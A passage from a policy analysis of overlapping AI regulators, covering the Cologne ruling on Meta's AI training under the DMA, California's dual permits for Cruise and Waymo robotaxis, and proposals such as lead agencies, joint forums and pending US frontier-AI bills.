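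The consumer organisation also argued that Meta would break the DMA by putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set. The Cologne court disagreed because it read "combining" data under the DMA as deliberately linking one person's data from one service with the same person's data from another. In its view, Meta's plan to put broken-up and partly de-identified posts into an unstructured pool did not do this.

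The court gave several reasons:

- Article 5 of the DMA is a closed list of prohibited practices, so a practice isn't forbidden merely because it resembles one on the list.
- Article 5(2) grew out of the Bundeskartellamt's Facebook case, which was about detailed profiles of individual users.
- The article lets a user consent to the combination, which makes most sense if the data belong to that user.
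- A Commission decision of 23 April 2025 against Meta described combining in terms of the same person's data.

Some German scholars take the opposite view, and the court acknowledged that they have a point. The article is meant to stop a gatekeeper from gaining an advantage by pooling data from several services, and better AI training is such an advantage. A rival with only one social network can't build the same dataset. The court's reading fits the history of the rule better than its purpose.

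The Commission's decision gave limited support. Meta had shown the court only an excerpt, because the text was still confidential, and the court admitted it could not tell from the excerpt whether the definition was complete. According to CR-online (2025), the decision was published on 18 June, 26 days after the ruling. The court said it could not ask the Commission for its opinion in an urgent case, as it could have in ordinary proceedings. It therefore had to interpret a law without hearing from the authority that enforces it, and had seen only the part of that authority's decision that Meta chose to show.

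### Joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB have since tried to agree on how the DMA and the GDPR fit together. In October 2025 they endorsed a draft of their first joint guidelines, according to *DMA and GDPR* (2025), a notice from Malta's privacy authority, the IDPC. The draft explains how gatekeepers can comply with both laws, while the Commission stresses that each body keeps its own powers.

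In March 2026, the two bodies published more than 100 responses to their public consultation, MLex's *Consultation feedback on DMA, GDPR interplay published by EU Commission, EDPB* (2026) reports. The European Commission (2026) described broad support for the initiative and expected to adopt the final text in the last quarter of the year. A spokesperson confirmed in May that it should appear by the end of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission to publish guidelines on relationship between DMA and GDPR* (2026). By then, gatekeepers will have had to obey both laws for more than two and a half years without an agreed explanation of how they interact.

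Guidelines agreed in advance could prevent conflicts that a consultation rule only manages case by case. If the final text explained whether an AI training set counts as combined data, a court with no time to ask the Commission could consult the guidelines instead. The court could still disagree with them, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the laws mean. A shared text also won't remove duplicated work, as the American study of the Federal Register suggested.

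The Board is working with the Commission's AI Office on similar guidelines for the AI Act and EU data protection law, according to its *109th Plenary meeting*. These guidelines are more directly relevant to AI developers, since the Cologne court had to guess how the two laws fit together.

### The price in time

Between Meta's pause in June 2024 and the start of training, 347 days passed.

| Stage | Dates | Days |
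|---|---|---|
| The DPC and Meta discuss the plan | 14 June to 4 September 2024 | 82 |
| The Board prepares its opinion | 4 September to 17 December 2024 | 104 |
| Meta revises the plan and the DPC reviews it | 17 December 2024 to 14 April 2025 | 118 |
| Users have time to object | 14 April to 27 May 2025 | 43 |

Meta began training 11 months later than it had planned. Consultation between authorities directly accounts for the 104 days the Board took to produce its opinion, and for an unknown part of the next stage, when the DPC collected comments from its counterparts. Meta would have had to give users some notice even if there had been only one privacy authority.

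Meta's own estimate is higher. Semjon Rens, its public policy director for the German-speaking countries, wrote that EU regulation had delayed the European launch of its most advanced model by 6 to 18 months and limited what the model could do, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta AI training will be challenged at Europe’s highest court*. His estimate covers all EU regulation, and he gave it just before the Cologne hearing, when Meta had an interest in emphasising the harm.

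In the Facebook case, the Bundeskartellamt contacted the privacy authorities three or four months before its decision, and they raised no objection. Litigation took far longer, including 27 months for the Court of Justice to answer the Düsseldorf court's questions. But the Court's answer set out consultation rules that other competition authorities can now use without going to court.

The delay over AI training led Meta to improve its safeguards and the authorities to accept a shared set of criteria. By the hearing in Cologne, the Hamburg authority and the court differed by only 11 months on when users should have expected Meta to train AI on their posts.

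However, the authorities differed less in their actions than in their opinions on whether the training should go ahead. Fuchs told Computer Weekly afterwards that his office still thought the training should stop, and that he was "quite sure" the Court of Justice would eventually decide the matter. The consumer organisation was then still considering whether to pursue its main case. If a German court refers the question to the Court of Justice and the answer takes as long as it did in the Facebook case, Meta will have been training on the disputed posts for more than two years by then.

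## Two state permits for one robotaxi fleet: Cruise in San Francisco

Meta needed no permit to train AI on its users' posts, so European authorities could only object to its plan. In California, a company needs permission from two state agencies to carry paying passengers in driverless cars. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had both permissions when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in October 2023. Three weeks later, one agency took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, although the other had voted in August to let the company expand. This is the strongest example from AI of overlap working as a backstop, though the double permit only partly explains the outcome.

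### Who has to agree

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, first for testing and then for commercial deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses companies that carry passengers, and it requires applicants to already hold a DMV deployment permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, handles vehicle defects and collects crash reports.

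The two state agencies have different aims. The DMV judges whether the car can drive safely. The commission has four goals for robotaxis: protecting passengers, spreading the benefits to all Californians, improving transport for poorer communities and cutting emissions. It mainly reviews a "passenger safety plan", which covers things like how a rider can reach the company in an emergency.

Both agencies must approve a paid service before it can start, but either can stop it. If the DMV suspends a company's permit, the commission's permission lapses automatically. The commission can also suspend a company by itself, even after the DMV has lifted its suspension.

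### The vote and the halved fleet

In December 2022 Cruise asked the commission to let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. It could already charge in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and it could give free driverless rides anywhere in the city at any time. The DMV had already approved the whole city.

San Francisco's transport agencies objected. They reported 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars, mostly Cruise's, between late May and December 2022. They had learned of these stops through 911 calls. Some cars had blocked buses, and one had run over a fire hose. The agencies wanted the commission to keep the cars out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and to let the fleet grow only in steps.

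The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) called these incidents concerning but did not cap Cruise's fleet or narrow the area the DMV had approved. The commission reasoned that vehicle safety was the DMV's responsibility. It also noted that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its driverless permit, none with injuries.

The city had calculated that Cruise's cars had injury collisions much more often than human drivers did. The commission rejected the figure because it rested on about 790,000 miles and four collisions. Another vehicle had struck the Cruise car from behind in three of the four, and a safety driver was on board in three. The statistical objection is sound, since a count of four is compatible with a true average from about one to ten. But that uncertainty could equally justify expanding in steps, as the city had asked.

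The commission approved the request on 10 August 2023 by three votes to one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). The commission gave Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, similar permission the same day.

On 17 August a Cruise car entered a junction on a green light and collided with an emergency vehicle on its way to a call. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night, as KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports. Cruise could have refused, because the DMV's only formal power at the time was to suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background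 paper for legislators.

### What Cruise left out

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in a crosswalk and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise briefed the authorities the next day. The two state agencies learned of the dragging at different times:

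| October 2023 | DMV | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sees a video that ends when the car first stops | Hears by phone that the car stopped at once |
| 5 | | Asks Cruise for information, including video |
| 11 | Is trying to get a longer video | Learns this at a meeting with the DMV |
| 13 | Receives the full video | |
| 19 | | Receives the full video |
| 24 | Suspends Cruise's driverless permits | Its permission for driverless service lapses automatically |

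The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gave two reasons: Cruise's cars might not respond safely when a pedestrian was hurt, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV added that it had learned only from another government agency that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian. Transport Topics identified that agency as NHTSA.

Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the complete video several times on 3 October, according to The Robot Report. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that both accounts were partly right. OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reports that Cruise's staff tried to play the full video, but a poor internet connection kept freezing it, and the staff did not mention what the officials had probably missed. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators,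 but did not find that Cruise had deliberately hidden the dragging.

That conclusion is hard to reconcile with what Cruise later admitted. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had agreed to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record to impede its investigation.

### The penalties and the end of the service

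Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). Three authorities then penalised the company for much the same omission.

| Authority | When | Penalty | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 | Withheld information for 15 days |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million | Left the dragging out of crash reports |
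| Federal prosecutors | Later in 2024 | $500,000 | Filed a false report with NHTSA |

The commission fined Cruise the maximum it could impose, $7,500 a day, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) reports that Cruise had first offered $75,000, and that the commission relied on the law firm's report instead of granting the city's request for an independent investigation. NHTSA also required a plan to improve crash reporting, and the prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case.

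The fines totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million settlement Cruise paid the pedestrian. The suspension did far more damage to the business. Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in late 2024 and announced in February 2025 that the service would not return.

### Did the second permit prevent harm?

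The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023) welcomed the DMV's decision and asked the commission to reverse its approval. A supporter of overlap would see this as the theory working in practice, because the DMV could still stop an expansion that the commission had approved despite the city's warnings.

Both agencies had already approved the expansion, so requiring two permits didn't screen Cruise out. This was partly because the two reviews weren't independent. In the earlier example of three authorities reviewing one model, extra approvals caught more mistakes because each authority judged the same question for itself. In Cruise's case, the commission left vehicle safety to the DMV. The city had given the commission a list of incidents in which cars got stuck in traffic, but the commission had decided not to act on that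 evidence. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV knew of such incidents only through social media and news reports.

The commission probably couldn't have prevented the October accident by voting no, either. Cruise could already offer free driverless rides anywhere in the city at 9:30 p.m., so the same car could lawfully have been at the same junction. Paid rides gave Cruise a reason to run more cars, but the DMV had halved the fleet by then. If accidents rise in proportion to the number of cars on the road, that cut halved the risk during the six weeks before the accident.

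The DMV's suspension could only prevent later harm. It ended driverless service by a company whose cars had shown a dangerous flaw and whose staff had kept quiet about it. Nobody knows how many injuries the suspension prevented, or how many it caused if passengers switched to worse drivers. But the DMV's ability to suspend Cruise after both permits were in force mattered more than the second permit.

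It's also possible that a single agency would have done the same. The DMV would have had the same powers without the commission, and it suspended Cruise 22 days after the accident. A more useful comparison is a merged agency that had both sets of aims and had just voted for the expansion. To suspend Cruise, it would have had to weigh the benefits it had recently cited and admit a mistake. The commission didn't order Cruise to explain itself until 1 December, 60 days after the accident. This is only weak evidence that a merged agency would have been slower, because the commission had no reason to hurry once the DMV had taken the cars off the road.

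The other objection is that a company that misleads one regulator can mislead any regulator. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its phone call to the commission, its meeting with the DMV or its reports to NHTSA. According to Luu's abridgement of the law firm's report, Cruise left it out all three times because its leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision.

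Having several regulators improves the chance that one of them notices a problem. The gain is smaller when a company gives them all the same account, and it disappears if the agency that notices doesn't tell the others.

NHTSA, which had issued neither permit, tipped off the DMV, and the commission learned from the DMV that a longer video existed. But the commission had asked for video on 5 October and received it two weeks later, so a single state agency that made the same request would probably have learned of the longer video by about 19 October. The overlap seems to have brought the discovery forward by days, which matters when the cars are still on the road. The Cruise case is therefore better evidence for having several agencies with separate sources of information than for requiring several permits.

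### Narrower powers, used on Waymo

The DMV had rarely used its power to suspend. By June 2026 it had taken formal action against only two companies, Cruise and the Chinese-American firm Pony.ai, according to the Assembly paper. An agency that can only shut a company down may tolerate many faults before it acts. Suppose a fleet's faults will do 6 units of harm. Suspending the fleet would prevent all of that harm but do 10 units of harm to riders, while halving the fleet would prevent 3 units and do 2. An agency that can only suspend will do nothing, because a suspension would do more harm than it prevents. An agency that can also halve the fleet will do so.

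New rules gave the DMV such intermediate powers on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. Companies must also report when a car gets stuck in traffic, and must answer emergency services within 30 seconds. A blackout in San Francisco in December 2025 had shown the need for that rule. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and one dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold.

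On 11 November the DMV used its narrower powers to bar Waymo from California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). In June, Waymo had filed a voluntary recall with NHTSA after 13 incidents in construction zones (Curry 2026, *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*), and had kept its cars off freeways until it could update their software. Three Waymo cars later drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101, and another tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo responded to the ban by saying that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway rides in its other markets too.

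The Waymo restriction is arguably a clearer example of a backstop than the Cruise case. After a federal recall failed to solve the problem, a state agency stepped in before anyone was hurt. The restriction also didn't affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets, whereas in 2023 the DMV would have had to suspend the whole permit or ask the company to cooperate voluntarily.

The new rules rely on the company to inform the DMV, a weakness legislators should have learned to avoid from the Cruise case. Since January 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must send the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 in urgent cases, but the police don't have to send the DMV a copy. The notices also carry no specified penalty, according to the Assembly paper.

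### The cost in time

Getting two permits also takes longer than getting one. Cruise waited 237 days for the commission's answer. Part of that time was for public comment, including an extension the city requested. Cruise could offer free rides in the meantime, so the wait cost the company fares but did little to reduce the public's exposure to its cars.

Waymo had a similar wait. The DMV approved its expansion across much of the Bay Area and Southern California on 21 November 2025. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the commission approved it on 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. The R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*, an opinion piece, calls the state's permitting notoriously slow. The delay is partly due to the commission's review depending on the DMV's decision. If the agencies reviewed an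 application at the same time, they could keep both checks with less delay. Much of the burden here comes from reviewing in sequence, whereas in the earlier permit models it came from each office ignoring the others' fees.

But the wait for the commission delayed riders by nine months at most. After the DMV's approval, Waymo told CBS News that it expected to carry its first San Diego passengers in mid-2026 if the commission also approved. When the commission did so in August, Waymo was still preparing the San Diego service and said it would expand into the other areas gradually.

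## Lead agency, joint forum or single regulator: the proposals

California's DMV could take Cruise's cars off the road without asking the commission that had just voted to allow more of them. Legislators designing AI regulation can keep such an overlap, remove it or try to manage it. The usual designs are a single regulator, a lead agency, a coordinating forum, joint rules and deliberate duplication. Each changes at least one of four conditions in the models: the authorities' aims, their instruments, the order in which they act, and what they know. It matters which condition caused the conflict, because sharing information will not end a disagreement between authorities with different aims.

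### A single regulator and the Atomic Energy Commission

A single AI regulator would change both aims and instruments, because it would hold every tool and take every goal into account. It therefore couldn't enter the race that left the hypothetical safety and trade authorities with less safety and less trade than either wanted. Developers would also deal with only one office. The main objection is that a merged office weighs its goals against each other in private, and may favour the industry it deals with every day.

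The United States tried this arrangement with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from its reactors. In 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff into a separate branch, but both branches still answered to the same five commissioners.

*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how a dispute over emergency cooling systems then damaged the commission's credibility. These systems keep a reactor's core from melting if it loses its normal cooling water. At hearings in 1972 and 1973, experts from the commission's own laboratories questioned whether its rules for the systems were strict enough. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, giving licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission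 (NRC) and promotion to a separate research agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

The split didn't quickly change how the regulators behaved. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC. Much of its staff had come from the old agency.

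Later critics made the opposite complaint, that a regulator with no duty to count the benefits of nuclear power was too cautious. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation wouldn't unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. The small number of new American reactors is weak evidence for this complaint, because orders were already falling in the mid-1970s as costs rose and electricity demand slowed.

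The history therefore supports separating promotion from safety, but less strongly than people who cite it often suggest. The separation also worked in a setting where the promoting agency could pay for research but couldn't exempt a reactor from the NRC's licence, so the two agencies could do little to undo each other's work. That may not be true of AI regulators, for example if a trade office could waive a safety test.

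Supporters of a single regulator can reply that the old commission's real defect was a mandate that didn't rank its aims. A statute could set a minimum level of safety and let the regulator promote the industry only above it. This would address the problem that let the Commerce Department change its policy on chip exports so easily, which was that the weight given to each aim was unstated. But to be the only AI regulator, a new agency would also need powers that now belong to the FTC, the Pentagon and the export-control office, and without them it would be one more authority for developers to satisfy.

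### A lead agency

Appointing a lead agency is less drastic, because it changes the order in which regulators act but not their aims or most of their powers. American agencies have long done this in environmental reviews. When several must approve the same project, one leads the review and the others contribute. The monetary models also support the idea, since their results were less extreme when either authority moved first than when both moved at once.

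However, a lead agency may act first or decide last, and the two can have opposite effects. In the game between the safety and trade offices, each preferred to respond rather than move first. If a law made the safety office "lead" by having it test models before the trade office could grant exemptions, the trade office would have the advantage. The safety office would do better if it reviewed the trade office's decision instead.

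Acting first helps a regulator only if the other regulator can't undo its decision. European competition authorities, for example, must accept a privacy authority's formal decision on privacy law.

Another objection is that a lead agency will neglect aims outside its own mandate. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes consultation rules that can limit this. An agency may be allowed to seek another agency's advice, required to seek it, required to respond to it publicly, or required to get the other agency's agreement. The last requirement gives the other agency a veto and brings back the anticommons problem. Requiring a public response is probably the best compromise for AI, because the lead agency must show how it weighed the aims but no other agency can block it indefinitely.

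### Forums and joint rules

Freeman and Rossi argue that coordination is often more realistic than merging agencies and can keep some of the benefits of overlap. Britain tried a light form of coordination in 2020, when its competition, privacy and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The financial regulator joined in 2021. The forum has a small staff and a shared work plan. It changes what the regulators know and when they learn it, but each member keeps its own legal powers and duties.

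A joint forum costs little, needs no legislation and lets regulators find conflicts before they affect companies. British regulators cooperated in this way over Google's plan to remove third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people between websites, from its Chrome browser. The change was expected to improve privacy, but the competition authority feared that it would hurt Google's advertising rivals. The authority worked with the privacy regulator and in February 2022 accepted legally binding commitments from Google about how it would make the change. It also relied on its own enforcement powers, so the forum wasn't solely responsible for the result. Google later abandoned the plan, so the commitments were never fully tested.

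One objection to the voluntary forum is that its members can walk away from a disagreement. *Digital regulation: joined-up and accountable* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, recommended putting the forum on a statutory footing and letting it direct its members when their aims conflicted. This would have turned a way of sharing information into something closer to a lead agency, but the government left the forum voluntary.

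There is little evidence on how many conflicts the forum has prevented. In April 2024 it began a pilot service that gave companies informal advice on AI and digital questions involving at least two of its members. Counting the answers would measure demand for the service, but companies might have asked the same questions even if the regulators' rules had never conflicted. A better evaluation would track cases in which two regulators initially reached incompatible views, and record how and how quickly they resolved the disagreement.

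Joint rules go further because they tie the authorities' instruments together. Freeman and Rossi discuss the standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the federal road-safety agency, NHTSA, issued together in 2010. NHTSA regulated cars' fuel use and the EPA their greenhouse gases. The joint rule let a carmaker plan one fleet to meet both sets of federal requirements. Neither agency could easily change its standards without disturbing the shared arrangement, which gave both some of the commitment that was valuable in the monetary models.

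This was a favourable case, because a car that burns less petrol also emits less carbon dioxide. A safety office and a trade office could write a joint testing rule too, but they would have to agree on how much delay a safer model is worth. If they couldn't agree, there would be no joint rule, and each could act separately again. The study of the Federal Register also suggested that joint rules don't remove all the paperwork.

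### Duplication on purpose

Landau (1969), in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*, attacked the assumption that an efficient government gives each task to only one agency. Engineers deliberately duplicate important parts. If one brake system fails once in 100 uses and a separate one fails equally often, both fail together only once in 10,000 uses, provided the failures are independent. Landau thought duplication could likewise make public organisations more reliable than their individual parts. In the models' terms, duplication adds an independent source of information and gives a second office an instrument it can use if the first does nothing.

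Officials may work less hard when another agency does the same job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose their own effort and finds that several can do worse than one. Suppose that a thorough review catches 90% of dangerous models and takes an office 3 units of effort, while a routine review catches 50% and takes no extra effort. Catching the danger is worth 10 units of effort to each office, whichever of them does it.

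| Reviews | Danger caught | Net value to the first office |
|---|---|---|
| One office, thorough | 90% | 6 |
| One office, routine | 50% | 5 |
| Both thorough | 99% | 6.9 |
| First routine, second thorough | 95% | 9.5 |
| First thorough, second routine | 95% | 6.5 |
| Both routine | 75% | 7.5 |

A single office would do the thorough review, but when there are two offices, each prefers the routine review whatever the other does, and together they catch less than one would alone.

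Gersen (2007), in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law*, gives a reason for more optimism. Legislators can use shared jurisdiction to make agencies compete, which can give those agencies a reason to develop expertise. In the example, suppose an office loses 8 in reputation whenever it misses a danger that the other catches. Each office then prefers the thorough review, and together they catch 99% of dangers. Whether duplication works may therefore depend on whether the public can see which office missed what, which is difficult when reviews of AI models are secret.

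Ting also found that redundancy helps most when the agencies' preferences differ from those of the politicians who set them up. It helps less if one agency already wants much the same as the politicians do, or if the politicians can take the task away from an agency that disappoints them. So a president who trusts the safety office has less use for a second one, though legislators who distrust the president may value it more.

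### The White House task force

President Trump announced a task force on AI on 4 October 2026, after the year's contradictory decisions about Anthropic. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026), while *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) describes Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, as leading it with him. Its members also include Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

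The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the group began by commissioning a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. The study covers cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models. The listed topics don't include competition, trade or privacy, although the conflicts between authorities often involve them.

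The members disagree about what the task force is for. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are among those who have encouraged some oversight, including the Commerce Department's voluntary reviews of models. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and Michael worry that regulation will slow development or reduce competition. Kupor denies any "daylight" between the president and the others, since all of them want America to win. But the theory of shared targets requires agreement on how much safety and how much speed to aim for, and people who all want America to win can still disagree about that.

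The strongest argument for the task force is that, unlike the British forum, it has someone above it who can settle disputes. Clayton is also used to coordinating agencies he doesn't run. Congress created the intelligence director's post in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to make the intelligence agencies work together. But most of those agencies, including the NSA, belong to other departments, which limits the director's role. The same is true of the AI authorities, so Clayton needs the president's backing to overrule a cabinet secretary.

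So far, the group mainly shares information and asks companies to act. It has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Kupor and other officials argue that such audits, and reports made directly to company boards, would have serious consequences under securities law. If so, securities regulators and shareholders would gain some influence over AI safety, though mainly at publicly traded companies.

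Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. Such a division would change the agencies' regulatory tools more than anything the task force has done so far. If clear, it could prevent two agencies from regulating the same conduct, but it wouldn't remove cross-effects like that of the June export order on American users.

### The president as coordinator

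The president may already be the joint decision-maker if he can tell every agency what to do. Commerce and Defense have long answered to him. The FTC had more independence because the law allowed a president to remove its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935, but it weakened the FTC's independence in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a commissioner whom Trump dismissed in March 2025. In February 2025, Trump had also issued an executive order requiring independent agencies to submit their significant rules for White House review.

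Presidential control changes the aims agencies pursue and lets one person make the final decision. Freeman and Rossi think the president is well placed to promote coordination, and voters can blame a president more easily than an obscure committee. After *Slaughter*, a president who wanted a joint slowdown of AI development would have more power to replace FTC commissioners who opposed it, though state governments and private plaintiffs could still sue.

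The events of 2026 are a reason for doubt. The president already had the power to stop the Pentagon from excluding a company whose model the NSA was using, or to tell Commerce and the Treasury to settle their differences over chips. In August, the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office asked the administration which agencies and officials decided on the release, export and continued use of AI models. It mentioned Commerce, CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, among others. Senators evidently still couldn't tell who was in charge, even though the president had formal power over all of these offices.

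Presidential control also makes it harder for agencies to commit to their rules. Developers have less reason to rely on a rule if the president can reverse it the next day, and another agency that dislikes the rule can lobby the White House instead of accepting it. A similar argument supports making central banks independent.

Political pressure can also undermine the benefits of duplication. If two offices each independently miss one dangerous model in ten, only 1% get past both. If the White House successfully presses both offices to approve one dangerous model in twenty, that share rises to about 6%. Most of the failures then come from the pressure, so a third office that answers to the same president would hardly help.

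Defenders of presidential control can reply that independent agencies make mistakes that nobody can correct until a commissioner's term ends. They can also point to how quickly Commerce reversed its order against Anthropic. That is a good argument for letting the president intervene in an emergency. It is less convincing for everyday regulation, where requiring a published reason and a waiting period for any presidential override would keep most of the benefit and let companies plan.

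### Three bills and one department

Congress could change the authorities' powers more permanently. As of early December, three main bills on frontier AI were before it. Hashim and colleagues report that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who evaluates models | Distinctive powers |
|---|---|---|
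| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and limits on how fast capabilities may grow |

All three proposals would mainly change the legal tools that regulators use. Commerce would no longer need to stretch export controls to stop a release, as it did in June. The MONITOR Act would also require a safety review before release. The SAFE AI Act would extend testing to models that a company uses only internally, which export rules may not cover.

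Independent verification organisations have the advantage of private-sector expertise, but they could compete by being lenient if developers can choose among them. Government evaluators avoid that problem, though they cost more public money and are hard to recruit.

Choosing the Commerce Department raises the question that Congress faced in 1974, because the Commerce Secretary promotes American exports and would also supervise the safety regulator. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have appointed a new under secretary with the power to write rules, according to the *frontier act section by section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. The chip rules suggest that safety decisions under this arrangement could depend heavily on who is Secretary.

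Commerce has a practical advantage because it already houses CAISI and the export-control staff. A new agency would have to recruit its own experts while models kept improving. Even with an existing department, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Secretary would get emergency powers to halt development almost immediately. One compromise would be to keep the regulator in Commerce but give its head a fixed term and require the Secretary to publish any order overruling the regulator.

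A 2024 U.S. Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, had already proposed an office in the Commerce Department for the same general purpose. A LessWrong forum post, *the frontier act barely creates its implementing office*, objected that the July FRONTIER Act created its new under secretary in a single line of the definitions, yet gave that official many duties due within 180 days. The warning applies to all such proposals, because an office without staff or money could have final legal authority but be unable to exercise it.

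The three current bills also keep some duplication, because none would override stronger state laws. California could therefore still act if the federal regulator didn't, but a developer might have to satisfy several sets of rules. The July FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have stopped states from passing new laws on the transparency, auditing and incident reporting of frontier AI.

### Which committee writes the law

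Congress has its own overlapping jurisdictions. The Commerce Department's export controls mostly fall to the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees, while its standards institute, which houses CAISI, falls mainly to Senate Commerce and House Science. Each committee therefore tends to see one part of the department's work. In June, House Science advanced a bill to put CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, also introduced the FRONTIER Act in July but hasn't formally joined the revised version.

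Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, was negotiating a safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had stopped without an agreed text, so the committee wouldn't act before the November election. A week later, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published a separate framework of six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The stalled talks were between the parties within one committee, so rivalry between committees can't explain all of the delay.

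Senator Ben Ray Luján thinks Congress needs a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy, according to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026). In November, Senator John Hickenlooper made a similar proposal to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two Democrats competing to lead the party in the Senate. His office wrote in a letter (2026) that the panel "could complement the work of our other relevant committees", so it would add a committee without taking jurisdiction from the existing ones.

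A dedicated committee could change the regulators' aims in the laws that set them. The remedies from monetary theory require compatible mandates, and a committee that considered safety, trade and competition together would be better placed to write them than one responsible for a single agency. But such a committee could also come to favour the industry, as happened with nuclear power. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy controlled almost all legislation on the subject from 1946 and became one of the industry's strongest supporters. Congress abolished the committee in 1977, less than three years after splitting the agency it oversaw.
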